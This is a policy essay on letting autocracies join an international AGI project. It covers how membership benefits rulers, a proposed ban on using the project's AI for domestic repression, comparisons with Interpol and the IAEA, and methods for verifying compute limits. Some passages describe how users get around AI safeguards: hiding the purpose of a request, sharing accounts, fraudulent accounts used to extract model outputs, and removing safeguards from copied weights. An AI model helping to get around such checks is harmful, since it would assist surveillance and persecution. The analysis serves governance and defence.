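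How an AGI project should respond depends on which explanation is right. If easy money causes the damage, the project could limit what it pays out and watch for side payments between members. If the cause is a weaker fear of punishment, the benefit comes from the seat itself, and cutting the payments would do little. A seat may also bring physical safety. Smith and Vreeland (2023) argue in *UN Security Council membership* that elected members win the attention and protection of the great powers, which makes others less likely to attack them.

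### Protection from criticism

States elect the 47 members of the UN Human Rights Council for three-year terms. The council has much the same problem as the commission it replaced, which lost credibility partly because governments with poor human rights records could join it and weaken its work.

In 2022 the United States and its allies drafted the UN Human Rights Council's first resolution on China's abuses in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live, but the council voted it down. Bolivia, Indonesia and Senegal joined consolidated autocracies in opposing it, and Argentina, Brazil and India abstained. *The Backsliding Bloc* (Meyerrose and Nooruddin 2025) classifies these six countries as democratic backsliders.

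Meyerrose and Nooruddin found that, in votes from 2006 to 2023, backsliders became more likely to side with autocracies against Western democracies on the most contentious and intrusive resolutions. Backsliders and autocracies still differ in other ways, and the researchers expect backsliders to stay closer to the West on matters such as trade. Their earlier paper, *Trojan Horses in Liberal International Organizations*, covers votes up to 2021 and shows backsliders voting more often against resolutions that name a particular country, whichever country it is. The likely motive is reciprocity, since a government that expects criticism of its own record would like other governments to vote against that criticism.

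These studies show how governments vote, but not whether the votes keep them in power. Still, the pattern suggests that an authoritarian member of an AGI board would resist any report that named a member for misusing the project's models, and that it could expect some help from democracies in decline. Even without a vote, the founders might treat a partner leniently if they needed its money or data centers.

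President Joseph Kabila of the Democratic Republic of Congo claimed victory in the 2011 election. Local observers called the election fraudulent, and the United States and the European Union questioned the result. Five African organizations then issued a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the election. According to research that Cottiero and Haggard cite, the Americans and Europeans lost leverage over Kabila and softened their criticism.

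### Whether recognition abroad wins support at home

Rulers clearly value foreign approval, because they go to some trouble to get it. Of the 29 organizations in Cottiero and Haggard's sample, 20 had sent observers to members' elections. In 2012 observers from two African organizations declared legislative elections in the Republic of Congo "free, transparent and credible", although the authorities had arrested and disqualified an opposition politician. In 2021 the secretary-general of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization toured Xinjiang and told Chinese state television that reports of abuses there were false.

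It is much less clear whether citizens are persuaded. Cottiero and Haggard cite survey research and case studies suggesting that friendly election observers convince at least some voters that a vote was fair. But those observers are judging a specific election, and giving a government a seat on a board doesn't involve judging anything it has done.

Kuzushima, Umeyama and colleagues (2024), in *When International Organizations Help Domestic Leaders Avoid Blame for Unpopular Policies*, argue that leaders can use an international organization's endorsement to win support for a disputed policy and deflect blame for it, though this depends on what people think of the organization. They ran their survey experiment in Japan, where people can read criticism of both the government and the organization. Chinese or Saudi citizens would hear about an AGI project mainly from media that their governments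 control, which might make the endorsement more persuasive or might make people discount it.

A seat in the project could plausibly make an authoritarian government more popular at home, but this claim is close to untested. The best test would be to tell some citizens of an autocracy that their country had joined a prestigious international body, tell others nothing, and then ask both groups about their government. There is little such evidence, if any, and it would be hard to collect because people who fear the police may praise the government whichever group they are in. The claim should therefore carry less weight than the evidence on money.

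### Whether membership makes autocracies more democratic

Older research gives more reason for hope about letting autocracies in. In the early 2000s the political scientist Jon Pevehouse found that autocracies were more likely to become democracies if they belonged to regional organizations made up mostly of democracies. Such organizations can pressure a ruler and reassure generals and business owners that a new democratic government will not ruin them. They also make it harder for a later government to reverse democratic reforms.

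It is hard to know how much of the democratization the organizations caused, because new democracies often joined to protect reforms they had already chosen. Research by Meyerrose suggests that international organizations can unintentionally contribute to backsliding in new democracies. An organization also loses much of its leverage over a country once that country joins, as the European Union learned with Hungary.

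In one of Cottiero and Haggard's placebo tests, countries whose least authoritarian organization was more democratic did not improve more than others. This is evidence against the idea that belonging to organizations alongside democracies pushes autocracies towards democracy. Pevehouse studied complete changes of regime, while Cottiero and Haggard measured gradual movement on a scale, so both could be right. A democratic organization may help a country that is already in transition and do nothing for one whose ruler is secure. China and the Gulf monarchies look much more like the second kind.

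Western governments once hoped that even China and Russia would liberalize as they joined international institutions, as Meyerrose and Nooruddin recall. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its economy has grown enormously since then, but it remains one of the least democratic countries in the world. The WTO never required its members to hold elections, and membership and wealth together were not enough to make China democratic, though nobody can say what the country would look like if it had stayed out.

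It was reasonable to hope that trade would liberalize China. Trade made the government depend on millions of workers, private firms and foreign customers, and people with property and education might have demanded a say in government. Profits from AGI would instead reach the treasury from abroad, much as oil money does, and the ruler would need hardly any of his citizens to earn them. There is therefore less reason to expect membership in an AGI project to liberalize an autocracy than there was to expect it of trade.

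### Which features of a project would decide the effect

A board dominated by democracies would be unlikely to rescue an autocrat in trouble the way the Gulf monarchies did in Bahrain. But democracies on the board could still pay for votes. If Bueno de Mesquita and Smith are right that aid given in return for Security Council votes harmed the countries that received it, rich democracies financed much of that harm.

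The temptation to buy and sell votes would depend on the voting rule. Under the founders' rule in Forethought's plan, a newcomer's vote would rarely or never change a major decision, so nobody would have much reason to buy it. If the rule let an authoritarian member help block the United States, that member's vote would be worth buying. Any arrangement that makes autocracies a real check on American power therefore carries some risk of enriching their rulers, especially in small states.

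The form of the payments probably matters more than the seat. Payments under a fixed formula do not rise when a ruler faces an uprising, but a fund that the board can spend at its discretion could become another Arab Monetary Fund. Cash is the easiest benefit for a ruler to pass to his generals. Vaccines, cheap medicines and published research are harder to divert to a few hundred people, though a government can still keep them from a region it wants to punish. Forethought's project could pay the reserved profits into accounts for individual citizens, or hold them in trust where a government would not allow that. A determined ruler could still tax the accounts, but only openly.

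The visibility of membership is its easiest feature to change. A project could send technical delegates to meetings instead of heads of state, hold its summits only in founding countries, and avoid giving prizes or ratings that a government could advertise. It could also publish its criticisms of members, so that membership brought some embarrassment along with the prestige. Published criticism would have less effect in a country where the government controls what people read.

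Governments would react differently to terms that offered power over the project but little to spend or show off at home. A small monarchy that joined for money and status would lose most of its reasons to take part. China has less need of the profits, and its main concern is presumably to avoid being at the mercy of an American AGI, so it might still want a seat with a vote that counted. Such terms would thus tend to attract the one authoritarian state that could seriously check the United States, and put off those whose votes would be easiest to buy.

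## Rules against using the project's AI for domestic repression

A project could withhold money and prestige from its authoritarian members but still give their police the AI itself, which the police would want most. The obvious remedy is to let every member use the AI but forbid them to use it to repress their own people. The effectiveness of such a ban depends largely on where the AI runs.

### What AI already does for repressive governments

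The best evidence comes from facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched records of almost three million government contracts with 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports. In the quarter after unrest in an area, local authorities bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

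It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy this technology where they expect trouble. Beraja and his colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, since some kinds of weather bring people onto the streets regardless of what the police have bought. Protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than it did elsewhere. The firms that won the contracts also benefited, releasing about 49 percent more software products over the next two years.

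The weather comparison is ingenious, but the economists accept that they can't estimate the effect on unrest directly. Local authorities that bought cameras may also have recruited more informers or pressed local newspapers not to report protests. The evidence that unrest leads police to buy the technology is stronger than the evidence that the technology prevents unrest.

A follow-up by the same four economists, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of unrest. AI imports from the United States showed no such bias. The importing countries' institutions tended to weaken at around the same time, but the imports may not be the cause, since a government that is already cracking down would probably buy the technology anyway.

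Language models also help with the reading and writing that repression involves. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that several accounts had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. According to its sales material, the tool sent Chinese security services reports on protests in the West. That October, OpenAI reported that a user with apparent links to the Chinese government had asked for help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and flag the movements of Uyghurs.

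A February 2026 report describes a user OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user later returned to have it edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. These reports cover only what OpenAI caught, so they can't show how common such use is. In each case the user gave himself away by saying what the work was for.

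### Whom MacAskill's clause binds

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought addresses domestic repression in half a line. Countries outside the project that are in good standing receive commitments not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty "or to persecute people on its own soil".

The project and its members presumably make these commitments, since they appear in a list of benefits for outsiders, but the clause doesn't specify who makes them. If "its own soil" means the soil of the country receiving the promise, then the United States, for example, promises Brazil not to use AI to persecute people in Brazil. That adds little to the promise about sovereignty. If it means the soil of the country making the promise, members promise not to persecute their own populations, which would be a real limit on a member such as China. On either reading, an outside government that buys access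 to the project's models promises nothing about how it will treat its own people.

The rest of the draft doesn't fill this gap. A country could jail its critics and remain in good standing. Members' listed duties cover contributions, training runs and oversight, plus a general duty to abide by the project's other agreements, which might indirectly include the clause on persecution. The plan's summary keeps the promise about sovereignty but omits the one about persecution. A repressive government could even use the sovereignty promise against the persecution promise, by arguing that the project violates its sovereignty when the AI reads its ministries' requests.

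MacAskill expects many of his specifics to be wrong, and this one is easy to fix. The ban on using the models for domestic repression should apply to every government that uses them, member or not, and a government that breaks it should lose its good standing.

### Why repression is hard to define

Better drafting would not settle what counts as persecution. Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, unintentionally illustrated the problem at Interpol's general assembly in November 2026. He described an operation in which police from nearly 50 jurisdictions took down or blocked more than 50,000 phishing links, over 70 percent of them before criminals could use them. Lee called this "proactive disruption". Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *Hong Kong becomes China's security "super-connector"*, point out that police in China also intervene before anything has happened, using intense online monitoring. Few people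 would object to police stopping fraud in advance, but police can use the same methods to stop a protest.

Much of the software used in ordinary administration can also be used for repression. Software that finds terrorist recruiting videos can also find jokes about the president, and a program that sorts complaints to help a city repair its roads will also show in which districts people are angry.

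A treaty also cannot rely on the reasons governments give for targeting people. *Understanding and Interrupting Modern Day Authoritarian Collaboration* (Cottiero, 2024) describes how organizations run by autocracies help their members present crackdowns as counter-terrorism. Other governments use ordinary criminal charges. Belarus pursued the filmmaker Andrei Hnyot abroad on fabricated tax charges, and he spent a year in detention, according to Verfassungsblog's *Repression Through Interpol* (2026). Russia accused the theatre director Eugene Lavrenchuk of fraud. Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol* reports that he spent a month in jail in Naples and two more under house arrest, and that Interpol eventually deemed the case political.

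A treaty could ban particular capabilities, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, but democracies want those too. The European Union's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, but it makes exceptions for missing people and terrorist threats and does not cover national security. Requiring a court order for such uses limits a government only where judges sometimes refuse one. A ban based on purpose, such as a ban on using AI to persecute people, requires evidence of motive, and the government under suspicion holds most of that evidence.

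A short list of forbidden acts is probably the most workable choice. It could cover identifying people at a peaceful protest, sorting citizens by religion or ethnicity, and tracing a journalist's sources. Governments would still find many ways to repress people that the list didn't cover, but a reviewer could recognize a breach without having to determine what officials intended.

### Four ways the AI could reach a security service

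The project has the most control over how its AI is used when it hosts the model itself. It could log requests, cut users off, sell accounts only to named ministries, exclude the interior ministry, and train the model to decline repressive work. Forethought already describes the access outsiders would get as restricted.

Users can get around each of these measures. A health ministry can lend its account to the police, and determined users can get past identity checks even without a ministry's help. In February 2026 Anthropic, which doesn't sell its Claude models in China, accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Logs and refusals work best against people who explain what they are doing. The official who wanted to flag Uyghurs' travel could instead have asked for a program that matches two lists of names,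 which wouldn't have revealed his purpose, and then supplied the lists on his own computer.

Security services also dislike sending secret files to computers that foreigners run. This reluctance limits misuse, perhaps more than the logs do, but it also means that governments will press for private installations in their own buildings, where the project could not monitor use. They would have a legitimate reason to ask, since logs of everything a ministry wants to know would be valuable to American intelligence. If the project were serious about the ban, it would have to refuse such installations to everyone or explain why only some members could have them.

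Once a government has a copy of the model weights, nearly all of these controls fail, because it can remove the safeguards and use the model unobserved. A license could still forbid repression, but it couldn't prevent it by itself. The project could still use the supply of chips as leverage, because a government needs a great many of them to watch a whole population with a large model. If members could buy chips only while they respected the ban, the project would keep some influence over a government that already had the weights, at least until that government had bought all the chips it needed.

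Products pose a different problem, because the repression may happen several steps away from the project. A company with a legitimate account could use AGI to design a cheap camera that recognizes people by their walk, then sell it to a dealer who supplies the secret police. The camera would run without the project's computers. Forethought's proposal would let countries in good standing trade for products that AI has developed, so such sales could be common. The project could write resale limits into its contracts with companies and close the accounts of those that broke them. But it could not recall cameras already sold, and a rival manufacturer could copy them.

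An engineer who spends three years on the project learns which training methods work and which fail, and can use that knowledge at home without taking any files. Dividing the work so that few people understand all of it would help. Secrecy agreements would also help with engineers from countries with independent courts, but they offer little protection if an engineer's own government asks for the information. The knowledge is at least slow to use, because a security service would still need a capable team and plenty of computing power to turn it into a working system.

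A ban would be most effective while the AI stays on the project's computers, and would weaken once anything leaves them. Even if the ban were perfectly enforced, states could still use the best published models for repression, so it would deny them only the extra capability of the project's AI.

### Interpol's ban on political use

Interpol is the closest existing example of this arrangement. Its 196 member countries, which include democracies and autocracies, share a system for finding people, and its constitution forbids them to use it for politics. The best-known tool is the red notice, a request to police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest someone pending extradition. Article 3 makes it "strictly forbidden" for the organization to undertake political, military, religious or racial activities, and Article 2 commits it to the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

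A task force of lawyers, police officers and analysts examines each red notice before publication. INTERPOL's *Compliance and review* explains that they check, for instance, whether the wanted person is a refugee or an activist, and whether the request came during political unrest. Someone already subject to a notice can complain to a separate commission. Its decisions to delete a notice bind INTERPOL, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026).

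In 2024 the task force refused or cancelled 2,462 red notices and wanted-person "diffusions", which are alerts that a country sends directly to other countries it chooses. That was 54 percent more than in 2023, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued*. Most of these decisions had little to do with politics. The law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* lists 194 under Article 3, 111 under Article 2, and 2,157 for other reasons, such as requests that failed to meet the criteria. The commission removed at least 322 more notices that year, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026).

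Interpol has used such numbers to argue that abuse is rare. It told Euronews (2023) that only 483 of the 23,716 wanted-person alerts issued in 2021, or 2 percent, broke Article 2 or 3. But a count of refusals leaves out the cases that reviewers missed. The comparable figure for 2024 is at most 305, which could mean that governments had become more honest or better at disguising political cases.

Leaked files suggest that Interpol's reviewers miss many abusive requests. Red Notice Monitor, citing the BBC's investigation, reports that Interpol introduced extra checks on Russian requests after the invasion of Ukraine but still approved about 90 percent of them, and that roughly half of the notices people challenged were later removed. Free Russia Forum's *Interpol Shared Travel Data of Russians Living Abroad with Russia* (2026) reports that at least 700 people wanted by Russia complained over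 a decade and at least 400 succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to complain, so these figures don't show that half of all Russian notices are abusive, but they do show that the reviewers let through hundreds of alerts that Interpol later had to withdraw.

Part of the trouble is the workload. The task force has 45 people, and in 2025 Interpol handled 27,525 notices of all kinds and 30,015 diffusions. That is almost 1,300 per reviewer, or five or six every working day, not counting the old notices they have to recheck. Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF annual activity report for 2024* (2026) shows that complaints to the commission have grown too, with admissible requests rising from 975 in 2017 to 2,586 in 2024. An AGI project would receive more requests in a minute than Interpol handles in a year, so machines would have to read nearly all of them.

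More staff would not fully solve the problem, because Interpol assesses whether the political side of a case outweighs the criminal side, not whether the charges behind a notice are valid. *INTERPOL's Updated Repository of Practice* points out that this lets governments present political cases as ordinary crimes. Similarly, a monitor reading the logs of a hosted model could see the request but would have to take the government's word about the people it concerned.

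Corrections also come too late for some people. Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur, at Casablanca airport in July 2021 on a red notice that China had requested. Interpol withdrew the notice the next month, but Hasan spent 43 months in jail (Tatlow, 2026, *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*). Cutting off an AI account would likewise not help someone the police had already found.

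The most worrying lesson for an AGI project is that governments can get around Interpol's rules through a channel it has largely stopped monitoring. National police bureaus send one another tens of millions of direct messages a year through Interpol's network, and can use them to ask for someone's arrest. In 2024, members voted to bar Interpol's staff from reading messages they were not copied in on, unless the bureaus give permission or the staff become aware of a possible breach. A 2025 change limited the review commission too, and *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) concludes that these messages are now effectively free from oversight. A government whose notice has been rejected as political is barred from pursuing the case through Interpol at all, but it could message its counterparts the next day with little risk of detection.

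Interpol's members include most of the world's democracies, so autocracies did not impose this change on their own. Police everywhere prefer to communicate privately, and the members of an AGI project would probably want the same privacy when they use its models. A board could gradually weaken the logging of that use without repealing the ban on domestic repression.

Article 3 has still done some good. Hundreds of people have used it to clear their names, and reviewers can cite it when they turn a government down. Hosted AI could also improve on Interpol in one respect, because a project could stop its own model at once, whereas Interpol depends on national police to delete the alerts it has sent them.

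### Nuclear aid and surveillance exports

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) attaches a simpler condition to its help. Its statute requires it to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose, and governments that receive aid for a nuclear project must accept that limit. The agency can also withdraw help. In 2007 its board froze or restricted 22 of Iran's 55 aid projects after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. The condition is easier to enforce for reactors and nuclear material than for training, because inspectors can account for uranium but not for what a physicist has learned. Repression is even harder to inspect for, since it requires no special material.

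European export law fits the problem of products more closely. Under a 2021 regulation, a company needs a license to export unlisted surveillance technology if the authorities tell it that the buyer may intend to use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that learns of such a purpose through its own checks must report it. Authorities and exporters therefore assess the customer before the sale, which is the right time to do it. But the rule covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance, so a general-purpose AI could fall outside it even if it were the most capable surveillance tool available. An AGI project would do better to judge the customer and the intended use, regardless of what the product was designed for.

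### When a democracy objects

Democratic governments can resist such limits too. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that it had no interest in doing it. It also said that a supplier should not decide what the military could do.

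Dario Amodei replied that the law had not kept up with AI. He argued that American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Defense Department within hours, and soon added more explicit wording against surveillance of Americans. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, finding them probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

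The department had a reasonable objection to suppliers setting the limits, since a company's managers don't answer to voters and courts as an elected government does. A treaty would avoid that objection because the government would have agreed to the limits itself. But the department's own standard, under which a government could use the AI for any lawful purpose, would be disastrous in a project with authoritarian members. Rulers who write their own laws could do whatever they liked. And if Washington had that freedom while Beijing had to accept a list of forbidden acts, Beijing could fairly object that the list was directed against it.

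Forethought's voting rule would produce much the same inequality in practice. Enforcing the project's agreements counts as a major decision, so the other members could not enforce the ban against the United States without its consent. The nine founders would have barely enough votes to enforce it against China.

The project could make the ban more even-handed by making suspension the default after a breach. An independent commission, with powers like those of Interpol's commission, would suspend a ministry's access when it found a breach, and the board would need a major decision to restore it. If an American agency were suspended, the founders' rule would require the United States to persuade five other founders to restore its access. This would severely test Washington's willingness to share control, especially because half of the computers would be on American soil.

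## Verifying compliance inside closed societies

A joint project can act only on the breaches it detects. The most dangerous breach would be a member secretly building AGI on its own, because a government that succeeded would no longer have to respect the other members' votes. The project would also need to know that the computers a member has declared do only the agreed work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats these as separate problems, because even perfect monitoring of declared data centers would not reveal an undeclared one.

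Forethought's draft treaty bars members from training a model with more than $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations unless the project approves. Countries outside the project must verifiably stay under the same limit to remain in good standing. The project would therefore still have to check on China if it left China out, and it would probably have fewer rights to inspect.

Parshall calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) that a secret run of that size would take about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips two years. The site would draw about 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes. A joint project could carry out far bigger runs, so the secret model would probably be weaker than the project's. But the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling, and a cheating government could also use what its engineers had learned inside the project.

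### Why equal rights give unequal knowledge

Suppose the United States and China could each inspect 20 sites a year in the other country. How much an inspection reveals depends on the site, and Chinese inspectors would have much more public information to help them choose sites than American inspectors would. In the United States, companies file accounts and planning applications, neighbors sue over noise, and local newspapers report on large new buildings. An employee who leaks documents can usually find a journalist to publish them.

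If each country hides one data center, inspectors who can narrow the search to 22 suspect sites have a 91 percent chance of finding it in 20 visits. With the same number of visits, the chance falls to 50 percent for 40 suspect sites and 2 percent for 1,000. This is asymmetric verification, in which one side can check the other's compliance much better than the reverse.

Outsiders can learn some things about AI in China from available records and publications. Economists have studied facial recognition there using government contract records, and Chinese developers publish model weights and technical papers. But the government can withdraw such sources. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut foreign subscribers off from part of its collection. A government with a secret AGI project would presumably hide the records of that project first.

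### Why governments refuse inspectors

The obvious remedy is to give inspectors more access to the closed country. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments so often refuse. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. Let $\tau$ be the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm. Below some minimum, $\underline{\tau}$, cheating is worth the risk. But the access that raises $\tau$ also shows the monitoring state where its rival is weak. Above some maximum, $\overline{\tau}$, the monitoring state would do better to exploit that knowledge, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if

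$$\underline{\tau} \le \overline{\tau}$$

When a state's other secrets are close to what inspectors need to see, no level of access satisfies both sides. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the state could allow enough access to make cheating pointless. States can also do without inspections when they can see enough from outside. The naval powers limited battleships between the world wars because no one could hide a ship that took years to build. They reached no such deal on aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

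Without the government's help, outsiders can see less of a closed state than of an open one, so they ask for more access. Each visit also reveals more, because the government keeps more secret. Coe and Vaynman say a closed government would want to hide things such as corruption, the condition of the economy and dissent within the army.

Iraq shows how badly inspections in a closed society can end. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. He had reason to fear inspections, because the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials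 took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

A ruler might keep inspectors out of the data center that runs his government's domestic surveillance even if he was honoring the AGI agreement, because it would hold the files on the opposition. The same data center would also have enough computers to hide a training run.

### From the Baruch Plan to the INF Treaty

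The first attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control failed partly over inspection. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed that an international authority own or manage every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb. Its inspectors would have free access to every country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system worked.

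The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and wanted to keep its veto. It also objected to free-ranging inspection as interference in its internal affairs. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

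Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is only part of the explanation. Stalin had already ordered a bomb program, and he had little reason to trust an authority in which the United States could count on most of the votes. China could make the same objection to Forethought's plan, under which it would open its AI program to inspection while the United States kept a majority of the votes.

The Soviet Union later accepted inspections in principle but disagreed with the United States over how many. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, since no instrument could have determined them. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required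 inspections.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best evidence that a closed state can let inspectors in. It banned a class of land-based missiles, and satellites could not verify the ban because mobile launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, and Moscow refused. American officials then decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

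The second round succeeded because the negotiators asked for less intrusive inspections. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987, and by mid-1991 their countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Each side could make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, with the annual limit falling from 20 to 10. Each could also station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

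The treaty's inspections ended in 2001 as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia later suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, another nuclear treaty, a year after invading Ukraine. A closed government can let inspectors in and later shut them out without a court or newspaper at home making it explain why.

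AI is also harder to inspect than missiles. A sensor at a factory gate can distinguish one missile from another, but the same chips can train a forbidden model one week and a permitted one the next. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone", where civilian and military uses are so entangled that monitoring would expose both military and economic secrets.

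### What a clean year is worth

Imperfect monitoring can still be useful, and a simple example with assumed figures shows how useful. A partner believes there is a 10 percent chance that a member has a secret project. Monitoring would catch such a project within a year with probability $d$, and it never raises a false alarm. If the year passes and inspectors find nothing, the chance that the member is cheating becomes

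$$P(\text{cheating} \mid \text{clean year}) = \frac{0.1(1-d)}{0.1(1-d)+0.9}$$

A clean report lowers the partner's suspicion to about 1.1 percent if the chance of detection is 90 percent, but only to about 5.3 percent if it is 50 percent.

The amount of doubt a partner can accept depends on the stakes. Suppose the partner holds back its own AI program. It gains one unit if the member is honest, because the two avoid a race, and loses $L$ units if the member is cheating. The partner can expect to gain from holding back only if the chance of cheating is below $1/(1+L)$.

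| Loss if the member is cheating, per unit of gain if it is honest | Highest suspicion at which holding back pays | After a clean year with 90% detection | After a clean year with 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Holds back | Holds back |
| 30 | 3.2% | Holds back | Does not |
| 100 | 1.0% | Does not, narrowly | Does not |

If a partner would lose ten times as much from being cheated as it gains from holding back, it would not hold back when it sees a 10 percent chance that the other side will cheat. Even weak monitoring is enough to change that decision, because the chance only has to fall slightly. But governments that believe a rival's AGI could disarm them would put the loss much higher, and weak monitoring would not reassure them.

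With 50 percent detection, it takes four clean years to bring suspicion below the level that 90 percent detection reaches in one. Even that assumes each year is an independent chance to catch cheating, but inspectors who missed a site once will probably miss it again. Weak monitoring also makes cheating more attractive. If the partner therefore starts with 20 percent suspicion, a clean year with 50 percent detection lowers it to 11 percent, which is still higher than the starting level in the original example.

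Suppose China has a 90 percent chance of detecting cheating by the United States, and the United States has a 50 percent chance of detecting cheating by China. In the middle row of the table, China could then safely hold back but the United States could not, even if both were keeping their promises. Secrecy therefore hurts a closed government that wants American restraint, because it can't prove that it is complying.

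### Methods for checking AI

Satellites can look for data centers without the host state's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest size they can practically detect at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment of smaller sites looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. An automated classifier cited in the paper found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A 32-megawatt site should therefore be visible, unless its builder hides it. Parshall estimates that roughly fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, use enough electricity to hide one. China would have more such sites, because it has far more heavy industry. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, the range where a breach of Forethought's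 limit would begin.

Tracking chips from the factory onwards also depends little on how open a country is, because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. A registry would record each chip through packaging and installation, and inspectors would check that it was still in place. Chips that already exist are harder to track. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. A secret run at Forethought's limit would need about a fiftieth of that million. Chinese companies also make AI chips in China, so a registry would need inspectors in Chinese factories.

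Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Running around the clock, sixteen H100s and their cooling use about as much power as 20 American households. In British Columbia, the power company compared readings from different levels of its network to find cannabis farms of about that size that were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by over 80 percent. That company wanted to find the thieves, but in China state-owned companies run the grid, so inspectors would get their readings from the government they were checking. They could ask to install their own meters at substations, but a detailed map of a country's electricity use would also show an enemy what to attack in a war.

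Inside a declared data center, inspectors could use technical evidence from the computers to verify what they have been running, which is known as attestation. Baker and colleagues describe several versions. Security features in the chips could log their work, and software could compare the log with the owner's declaration without revealing the model. Alternatively, inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on computers they trust and compare the results. Power meters would then show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. These methods would work as well in an autocracy as in a democracy if the government let the equipment in. However, many of the necessary devices do not exist yet, and attestation cannot detect undeclared data centers.

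Interviewing people is the least expensive way to gather evidence, but it depends the most on their freedom to speak. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). An engineer who fears for her family will probably repeat what her government told her to say, especially with an official in the room. In 2002 the UN Security Council allowed inspectors to take Iraqi scientists abroad with their families for interviews, but the war began before any such interview took place.

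Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) suffered retaliation, and a study of public cases leaves out anyone whose government silenced them first. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates whistleblower programs highly effective against private violators but weak against states, because one country's program cannot easily reach insiders in another. Offering asylum to insiders and their families would help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that states would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI were widespread, and that this fear would also move insiders to speak.

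Both methods rely on secret projects needing many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to its first Gemini models. As AI takes over more of the research, a government could run a secret project with a much smaller and more loyal team, so evidence from insiders would become scarcer as AGI got closer.

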